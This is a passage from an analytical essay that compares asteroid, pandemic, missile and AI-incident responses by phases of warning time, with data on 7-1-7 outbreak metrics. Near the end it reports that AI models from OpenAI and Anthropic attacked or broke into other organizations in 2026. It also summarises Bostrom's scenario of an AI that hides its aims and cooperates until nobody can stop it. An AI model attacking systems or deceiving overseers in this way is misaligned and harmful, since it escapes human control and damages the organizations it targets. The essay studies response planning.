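Starting early can also mean giving up another mission. Barbee and colleagues found that NASA could divert OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft on its way to the asteroid Apophis, to fly past 2024 YR4 in late 2028. The spacecraft would then have missed its planned rendezvous with Apophis. The latest diversion date they considered was June 2027, a year before ground-based telescopes could check the threat again.

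When there is plenty of time, overlapping the phases may gain little. Cano and colleagues describe a Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) exercise in which a hypothetical asteroid threatened the Earth in April 2041. One option was to launch impactors before a rendezvous spacecraft had measured the asteroid's mass, using cautious designs that would not break up a weak asteroid, and to send more later. The other was to wait for the measurement, build impactors to match it, and launch them more than two years after the rendezvous spacecraft arrived. The results were comparable because better designs made up for the later start.

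The real SMPAG also chose to wait in the case of 2024 YR4. On February 5, 2025, when the chance of impact was 1.6%, it considered it premature to recommend missions and planned to reconsider by early May. Less than three weeks later, the threat had gone. With almost eight years left before the possible impact, a three-month delay put relatively little at risk, though this case doesn't prove that waiting is always right.

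### Cases that blur the phases

Overlap fits easily into the four phases as long as each step clearly belongs to one of them, but some steps don't. In one version of the 2024 YR4 study's plans for nuclear deflection, the same spacecraft would handle both characterization and implementation. It would arrive 30 days before the explosion and survey the asteroid, then release the device at a suitable distance and shelter on the far side.

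Characterization is defined by whether people know enough to choose a response, so the purpose of the survey matters more than the type of spacecraft. If officials have already committed to the explosion and need the survey only to set the distance, the survey is part of implementation. If the survey's results might lead them to call off the explosion, characterization and decision continue until they make that choice, and building the spacecraft was preparation. Either way, planners should count the flight time only once.

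A spacecraft can also change roles after launch. In *Feasibility Analysis of a Hypothetical Kinetic-impact Deflection of 2024 YR4*, Nakagawa, Takeuchi and colleagues (2026) considered using Hayabusa2, a Japanese spacecraft built to study asteroids, as an impactor. The years spent building it would not count toward the response time because they came before the threat.

Decisions can be harder to assign to a single phase than spacecraft are, because governments rarely make just one decision. SMPAG's draft *Planetary Defense Action Plan* (2018) allows weeks to months for approving the funding of a deflection mission and weeks to months more for approving its launch. According to the draft, every step requires decisions, and the greatest uncertainty in the schedule may come from society rather than technology. A government that pays for a design study has not committed to building anything,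 so the decision phase for the mission as a whole has not ended.

When a project needs several approvals, planners can give each one its own deadline and count only the time it delays the critical path. Four approvals of three months each add a year if engineers stop work every time, but may add very little if engineers can continue on a small budget while they wait. A single date for "the decision" would not show this difference.

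The 2041 exercise shows how well-timed approvals can limit the cost of overlapping phases. SMPAG recommended starting the scout's design in October 2024, when the fictional asteroid had a 10% chance of impact. The impact became certain in August 2025, about two months before officials had to approve the scout's construction. If an impact had been ruled out instead, they would have lost only the money spent on design. Officials approved construction of the deflection spacecraft in September 2026, but the scout would not reach the asteroid until April 2028, so the designs had to allow for a wide range of masses.

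Preparation before a threat appears takes no warning time. NASA has two small spacecraft called Janus, built for another mission and now partly disassembled in storage. They already existed when 2024 YR4 was discovered, so using them would take time for reassembly but not for construction. This advantage can appear in the four-phase division as a shorter implementation phase, but the division doesn't include the years and money already spent on building them. Someone comparing the total time and money needed for two responses would have to add those separately.

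Even a finished spacecraft might have arrived too late, because it would have had to wait for the right alignment of Earth and the asteroid. The study's first launch opportunity for Janus was in June 2028, with arrival in October, after the July deadline for launching a deflection mission. A more capable scout, ready when astronomers discovered the asteroid, would have avoided the construction delay but still waited about 11 months for a launch opportunity in December 2025. It would have arrived in early 2027, leaving engineers at least 16 months to adjust an impactor already under construction.

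### Whether the phases form a loop

These examples might suggest that the phases form a loop. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described combat as a loop in which each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Disaster response can look similar, because a measurement can rule out one response and suggest another, which may require a new measurement. Chambers and colleagues expect the same of a president's advisers in a nuclear crisis.

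A response can create a new threat. *2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* (Barbee, Chodas and colleagues, 2019) describes an exercise in which governments sent six impactors toward a fictional asteroid. One failed at launch, two broke down on the way and three hit the target. The impacts accidentally broke the asteroid apart, and a large fragment was still heading for Earth. No working spacecraft remained, and governments had not sent nuclear devices because they had failed to settle the controversy over using them. Planners had to start again, measuring the fragment and choosing a response.

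The loop describes what people do in such cases better than a straight line from detection to implementation does. Planners who follow the straight line could close the project when the first impactor hits, when they should still have an observer near the asteroid and a second response in reserve.

People can repeat a phase, but they can't recover the time they already spent on it. In the exercise, the planners returned to characterization in September 2024, with the fragment due in April 2027, which left them about two years and eight months for the second attempt. They could draw the loop as two four-phase sequences, with the second starting later and having fewer options. Similarly, a team that went back to studying 2024 YR4 in August 2028 would have missed the July launch deadline, no matter how good its new measurements were.

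Dividing warning time into four phases works best for asteroids, because their deadlines are nearly fixed. In an epidemic, a successful first response can postpone the next deadline. If cases are doubling every week and hospitals will fill up in three weeks, a measure that halves the number of cases gives officials about one more week, even if growth then resumes at the old rate. The four phases can still describe each attempt, but planners have to recalculate the warning time before the next attempt.

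## Four hazards compared, and which phase binds

People facing a threatening asteroid may have years to respond, and people facing a missile attack have minutes, but both have to get through the same four phases.

| Hazard | Detection | Characterization | Decision | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Uncertain, from days to decades (over half of those larger than 140 meters are still undiscovered) | 59 days for the Earth, 14 months for the Moon (2024 YR4) | No real case (a draft plan allows weeks to months per approval) | 4 to 5 years to build a spacecraft and hit the target (DART), then years of drift |
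| Pandemic | 10 to 43 days (Ebola in Uganda) | Weeks to identify the virus, most of a year to measure its severity (influenza, 2009) | 60 days (from January 23, 2020 to the United Kingdom's first lockdown) | Days for distancing, 11 months to authorize a vaccine |
| Missile attack | Almost none | 6 to 10 minutes | 2 to 12 minutes (estimates, no real case) | 3 to 5 minutes for silo missiles, about 15 for submarines |
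| AI system outside its limits | 10 days to 3 months (incidents of 2026) | Uncertain | Unknown for an emergency | 1 day to restore an older model, over 6 years for the EU's AI Act, no way to recall published weights |

The entries vary in reliability. No government has had to deflect an asteroid and no president has had to decide whether to launch under attack, so much of those two rows comes from plans, exercises and estimates. The AI incidents fell far short of catastrophe. Adding up a row would be a mistake because its entries come from different events and responses.

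### Outbreaks scored against the 7-1-7 target

Among these hazards, officials have timed large numbers of real responses only for disease outbreaks. Under the 7-1-7 target, they have seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to report it, and seven more days to complete seven early response actions. They have to investigate, assess the risk, confirm the cause in a laboratory, start treatment and infection control in health facilities, begin countermeasures in the community, inform the public, and set up a way to coordinate the work.

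Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied the target to 41 events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials chose events that represented their country's risks and had usable records. They reconstructed the dates and met for a day to agree on what had caused delays. Detection took a median of six days, notification less than one and completing the response eight, but the slowest detection took 157 days.

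Detection was most often late because health workers did not suspect the disease. Notification most often failed because the people who had spotted the outbreak did not tell the right authority. Slow laboratory work and shortages of money, medicines and protective equipment held up the response. Officials usually started quickly, taking the first response action within a day in 80% of the events, but had trouble finishing.

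Thailand has the largest set of results. Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, assessed 1,435 events from January 2024 to June 2025, about two-thirds of which involved a single patient. They aimed to include every infectious-disease event that met the national criteria for a health threat. The main obstacle to detection was patients waiting to seek care, the main obstacle to notification was poor coordination between public health offices, and the main obstacle to response was staff having too little training.

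Mom, Seng and colleagues (2026) found usable dates for 58 of the 134 events reported in Cambodia between January 2023 and July 2025 (*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection*). Almost half of the 58 involved H5N1 bird flu. Patients sought care late, private clinicians did not suspect the disease, and households did not report dead poultry, partly because they feared officials would cull their birds without compensation.

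Liberia's problems came later in the process. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics for detection* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026) covered 134 events from January 2024 to June 2025, most of them mpox outbreaks. Response teams lacked money, fuel, working motorbikes and laboratory supplies. In South Sudan, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* (Lako, Thon and colleagues, 2026) found that patients sought care late, internet connections were poor and resources were short.

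| Study | Events | Detected on time | Notified on time | Response on time | All three | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries (Bochner and colleagues) | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% | Response |
| Thailand (Watakulsin and colleagues) | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% | Notification |
| Cambodia (Mom and colleagues) | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% | Detection |
| Liberia (Jetoh and colleagues) | 134 | 71% | 98% | 59% | 43% | Response |
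| South Sudan (Lako and colleagues) | 18 | 50% | 91% | 56% | 44% | Detection |

Which phase scores lowest also depends on the disease. In the five-country study, officials detected foodborne and waterborne outbreaks in a median of one day but completed none of the five responses on time. They took a median of 38 days to detect outbreaks of diseases spread by insects and other carriers, but then completed four of five responses on time.

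A low score shows where officials took longer than planned, which is only one of the three meanings of "bottleneck." Thailand missed the notification target more often than the other two, yet its median notification took less than a day, so halving that interval would save almost no time in a typical event. The lists of bottlenecks call for the same caution, because in Liberia staff recorded 331 of the 542 bottlenecks in intervals that met their targets.

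### What the scores leave out

An outbreak that dies out before anyone notices it never enters the data, so the detection scores are probably too high. Missing dates also make the scores uncertain. Of the 58 Cambodian events with usable dates, health workers detected 36 on time. If they were late in all 76 of the others, the true score was 27%, and if they were on time in all of them, it was 84%. In Thailand, missing dates could change which score is lowest. The response could be timed in only 860 events, and if it was late in all the others, only 50% met the response target, while the notification score could not fall below 63%.

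The slowest events may be the most likely to be missing from the data. Liberia left out four events because laboratory testing was so delayed that staff could not apply the target. South Sudan had usable data for only nine of the 25 outbreaks before it adopted 7-1-7, compared with all nine outbreaks afterward.

The target has no separate interval for characterization, so the time it takes can be counted in any of the three intervals. Laboratory confirmation officially counts as part of the response. But in Thailand, staff date the detection of extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis to the first tuberculosis diagnosis and notify the authorities only after a culture has confirmed the resistance. The culture takes three to twelve weeks, so that wait counts as slow notification. In the five-country study, slow laboratory confirmation was the most common bottleneck overall, with 13 mentions spread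 across all three intervals.

In the 2026 epidemic of Bundibugyo virus, detection and characterization can be roughly separated. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) reports that the earliest documented patient in the Democratic Republic of the Congo fell ill on April 24. WHO learned of a deadly unexplained illness on May 5, according to *Signal integration challenges in African epidemic intelligence*. Early tests were negative because they could detect only the better-known Ebola virus, and the national laboratory identified Bundibugyo on May 14. By these dates, detection took 11 days and characterization nine. But *Known pathogen, unprepared system* cites modeling that puts the first human infection two to three months before the confirmation and, if that is right, detection took most of the time.

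Decision time is harder to find because it can be part of notification, when an official hesitates to report, or part of the response, when a team waits for permission to travel. The scores also stop at the early response. The 7-1-7 Alliance left out later measures, such as vaccine development and long public health campaigns, because they vary too much between outbreaks.

### Detection, because nothing can start without it

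Detection is necessary for a response, but that does not make it the binding phase, because a decision and implementation are necessary too. Some of the work can also be done before a threat is detected. For example, Uganda had experimental vaccine doses in the country before its 2025 Ebola outbreak began.

A better argument is that people can't hurry before they know there is a reason to. Once they know of a threat, ministers can meet on a Sunday and engineers can work nights, but until then detection can drag on. The longest detection time in the five-country study was more than twice the longest response time.

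Uganda's experience with Bundibugyo virus seems to support this. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) reports that an infected traveler entered from the Congo on May 8 and that a community leader alerted the health ministry on May 14. Officials completed the early response two days later. By July 8, Uganda had 20 confirmed cases, only five of them infected in Uganda. In the Congo, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counted 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 deaths by October 6.

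Speed explains only part of that difference. Two days after identifying the virus, Congolese officials already had 246 suspected cases in a region with armed conflict and widespread mistrust. Uganda began with a few travelers and had nearly two decades of practice with related viruses. Its six-day detection time is also counted from the border crossing, and would be 20 days if counted from the first known illness in the Congo.

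The argument fails for missile attacks, which satellites detect almost at once. It also fails for the many governments that knew of COVID-19 in January 2020 but took no strong measures until March.

### Decision, because officials leave warnings unused

This claim depends on three premises: that a usable warning reached officials in time, that they could have acted on it, and that acting sooner would have changed the outcome. All three hold fairly well for the "lost month" of February 2020, at least for testing and protective equipment.

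Bochner and colleagues cite a study of a fund that Nigeria's government set up to pay for early outbreak investigations. The median time to respond fell from six days to two. Officials had in effect made part of the decision before the outbreak by agreeing to release the money quickly.

Liberia's records seem to contradict the claim. In 542 entries, staff listed inadequate funding as a bottleneck 135 times and never listed "delayed approvals", though it was an option. The records may understate the problem, since officials may be reluctant to report their superiors' delays. It is also unclear which phase a lack of money belongs to, because the four phases don't include decisions made before the threat existed. A team without fuel is stuck in implementation, but it may lack fuel because a ministry rejected a budget request a year earlier.

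A more serious objection is that false warnings can be as convincing as real ones. Suppose officials receive 20 equally convincing warnings and only one is real. An inquiry into the resulting disaster will find that they ignored a good warning, but to act on it they would also have had to act on the other 19. Faster decisions are clearly better only when the response is cheap or easy to cancel, or when people can improve the evidence at the same time.

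### Implementation, because building takes longest

Building a spacecraft takes years, and developing a COVID-19 vaccine took most of a year. Those who argue that implementation is the limiting phase infer from this that the longest phase offers the most time to save. The low response scores in Liberia and the five-country study also support their view, because money and supplies were the main obstacles there.

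But how long implementation takes depends on the response chosen, and officials with little time left tend to choose something quick. Implementation will therefore look short in many emergencies because officials had no time for anything longer.

The longest phase may also be the hardest to shorten. When people can shorten the implementation phase substantially, they often have to do the work before the threat appears. For example, if an inquiry finds that a spacecraft took too long to build, its most useful recommendation may be to keep one built and in storage, which is a budget decision.

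### Halving one phase at a time

A fairer way to compare the claims is to take a particular response, cut each phase in half and see whether the outcome changes.

| Response | Half the detection time | Half the characterization time | Half the decision time | Half the implementation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up 2024 YR4 before a lunar impact | Still late | In time | Still late | In time |
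| England's first COVID-19 lockdown | Little change | Possibly fewer deaths | Probably fewer deaths | Little change |
| A COVID-19 vaccine | Little change | Little change | Little change | Ready in June 2020 |
| Launching silo missiles under attack | No change | About 2 more minutes to decide | A more hurried decision | About 2.5 more minutes to decide |
| Stopping the July 2026 AI attack from OpenAI's side | Still late | Still late | Still late | Still late |

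If 2024 YR4 had been heading for the Moon and engineers had waited for ground-based telescopes to confirm it in June 2028, their impactor would have been ready about eight months too late. Halving the 3.5 years between discovery and confirmation would have let them start in September 2026 and finish in early 2031, about a year before the last good launch date. Halving the 4.5 years of construction would also have been enough. Characterization was the easier phase to shorten, and therefore the binding one, because a few hours of observations with the Webb telescope could replace years of waiting.

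The answer is different for an asteroid that astronomers find late. The fictional 2021 PDC was due to hit six months after its discovery, too soon to build a spacecraft even in half the normal three years. Finding it halfway through the seven years since its earlier pass would have left about four years before the impact. DART took that long from the approval of its final design to its collision, so a mission on the same schedule would have left the asteroid no time to drift off course. Astronomers would have had to find it even earlier, or engineers would also have had to work faster.

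For England's lockdown, halving the 60-day decision phase would have moved the order from March 23 to February 22. If the official inquiry's disputed estimate is right, locking down even one week earlier would have roughly halved deaths in the first wave. If characterization had taken half as long, ministers would have known what they needed to know about 12 days sooner. That would have saved lives if they had still taken 60 days to decide. But if they were waiting for hospitals to fill, they would have acted on about the same date.

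The vaccine was different, because developers started work as soon as they had the genome. Halving the 326 days from the genome to the first authorization would have brought authorization forward to June 22, 2020, before Europe's autumn wave. Factories would still have needed time to make enough doses.

In a missile attack, the decision gets whatever time remains after the technical steps:

decision time = flight time − assessment and briefing − launch sequence.

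In the earlier example of a submarine attack, that leaves six minutes for the decision. Halving the four minutes of assessment and briefing would leave eight, and halving the five-minute launch sequence would leave eight and a half. Halving the decision time would only bring the launch forward by three minutes and increase the risk of a mistake. The decision is therefore the phase under the most pressure, but also the last one anyone should try to shorten. Relying on the attacked country's own submarines to retaliate later would gain far more time than speeding up computers or crews.

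If OpenAI had taken half as long to recognize that its models were attacking Hugging Face, it would have known on July 14, 2026, a day after Hugging Face ended the attack. OpenAI would have had to cut its detection time by well over half to stop the attack before Hugging Face did.

### AI without a known deadline

That attack had an end date, so we can work out how late OpenAI was. Nobody knows the deadline for preventing a loss of control over a much more capable system, so nobody can tell whether the response is late. Strictly speaking, then, no phase can be called binding.

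Planners can still compare the phases. If a response will be ready on day T, finishing one day sooner helps only if the deadline falls on that day. Therefore

gain from saving one day ≈ chance that the deadline falls on day T.

When the phases run in sequence, saving a day in any phase raises the chance of success by the same amount. A planner can therefore look for the cheapest days to save without knowing the deadline, and needs to estimate the deadline only to decide how much to spend. If the deadline were equally likely to fall on any day in the next ten years, for example, finishing 100 days sooner would raise the chance of success by about 2.7 percentage points.

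Faster detection is probably one of the least expensive ways to gain days of warning. For example, regular searches of stored transcripts could have revealed the break-ins by Anthropic's models much sooner at little cost.

The method is less useful for choosing between responses. A law that would take six years to come into force is worth starting work on if the deadline is ten years away, but if the deadline is one year away, officials would do better to work on emergency powers. They need at least a rough idea of the deadline to divide their effort between the two.

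Researchers disagree about how much warning there will be before an AI catastrophe. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described one way there could be almost none. An AI system with hidden aims might cooperate while it was weak, because people would correct it if it misbehaved, and pursue those aims only once nobody could stop it. Good behavior in tests would then be poor evidence of safety, and the first clear sign of danger could come too late for people to act.

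The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that the transition would be more gradual. He expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. On that view, AI would change society dramatically before becoming powerful enough to overwhelm it, and people would have time to learn from the failures of weaker systems.

Gradual change might still not produce an alarm that everyone accepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2017 that artificial general intelligence would have no equivalent of a fire alarm. A fire alarm is useful partly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. In a 1968 experiment he cited, smoke seeped into a waiting room. Three-quarters of the people who were alone reported it, but someone reported it in only 38% of the groups of three. People in the groups looked at one another,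 saw nobody reacting and stayed where they were.

The main dispute is whether a dangerous AI system would fail visibly before it could escape human control. The 2026 break-ins are some evidence that it would, since the models caused real harm without escaping for good. But they also give reason for doubt, because the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, and a more capable system that tried to hide would be harder to detect. Faster research would also shorten the warning time. If two years of progress at the old pace separated the first visible failures from an uncontrollable system, doubling the pace would leave one year.

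The main difficulty falls in a different phase for Christiano than for Bostrom. If Christiano is right, people will probably notice the danger, and the greater risk is that they will decide too late. If Bostrom's scenario is right, any response that waits for a clear sign will fail, so people would have to prepare a response, and perhaps carry it out, before they detected anything.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

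In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

The same bias can distort the length of a phase. A reviewer who knows how COVID-19 spread may think the evidence was already clear on January 23, 2020, which makes the United Kingdom's decision phase 60 days long. Another who thinks officials could not reasonably have justified a lockdown until a month later would count 29 days. From the same events, the first reviewer blames ministers for a month that the second attributes to scientific uncertainty.

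Almost any phase can look decisive if the example is chosen to fit it: detection in Uganda's 2022 Ebola outbreak, characterization in Guinea in 2014, decision in the United Kingdom in 2020, and implementation in low-income countries' wait for COVID-19 vaccines. These delays were real, but individual cases do not show how often each kind occurs.

Famous disasters are a particularly poor sample because a government that acts early and prevents an epidemic rarely faces a public inquiry, so the published cases overrepresent bad decisions. The 7-1-7 studies avoid some of this bias by including small outbreaks, but they cover threats that health workers already know how to recognize. *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies*, which examined 81 outbreaks in Uganda, found that frequent experience with similar outbreaks was among the best predictors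 of a fast response. Nobody has frequent experience with deflecting an asteroid or regaining control of an AI system.

To measure how often each phase causes a late response, researchers would need a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew which were real. Asteroid risk lists come close, because astronomers add an object when they first calculate a possible impact and keep a record of it after better observations rule the impact out.
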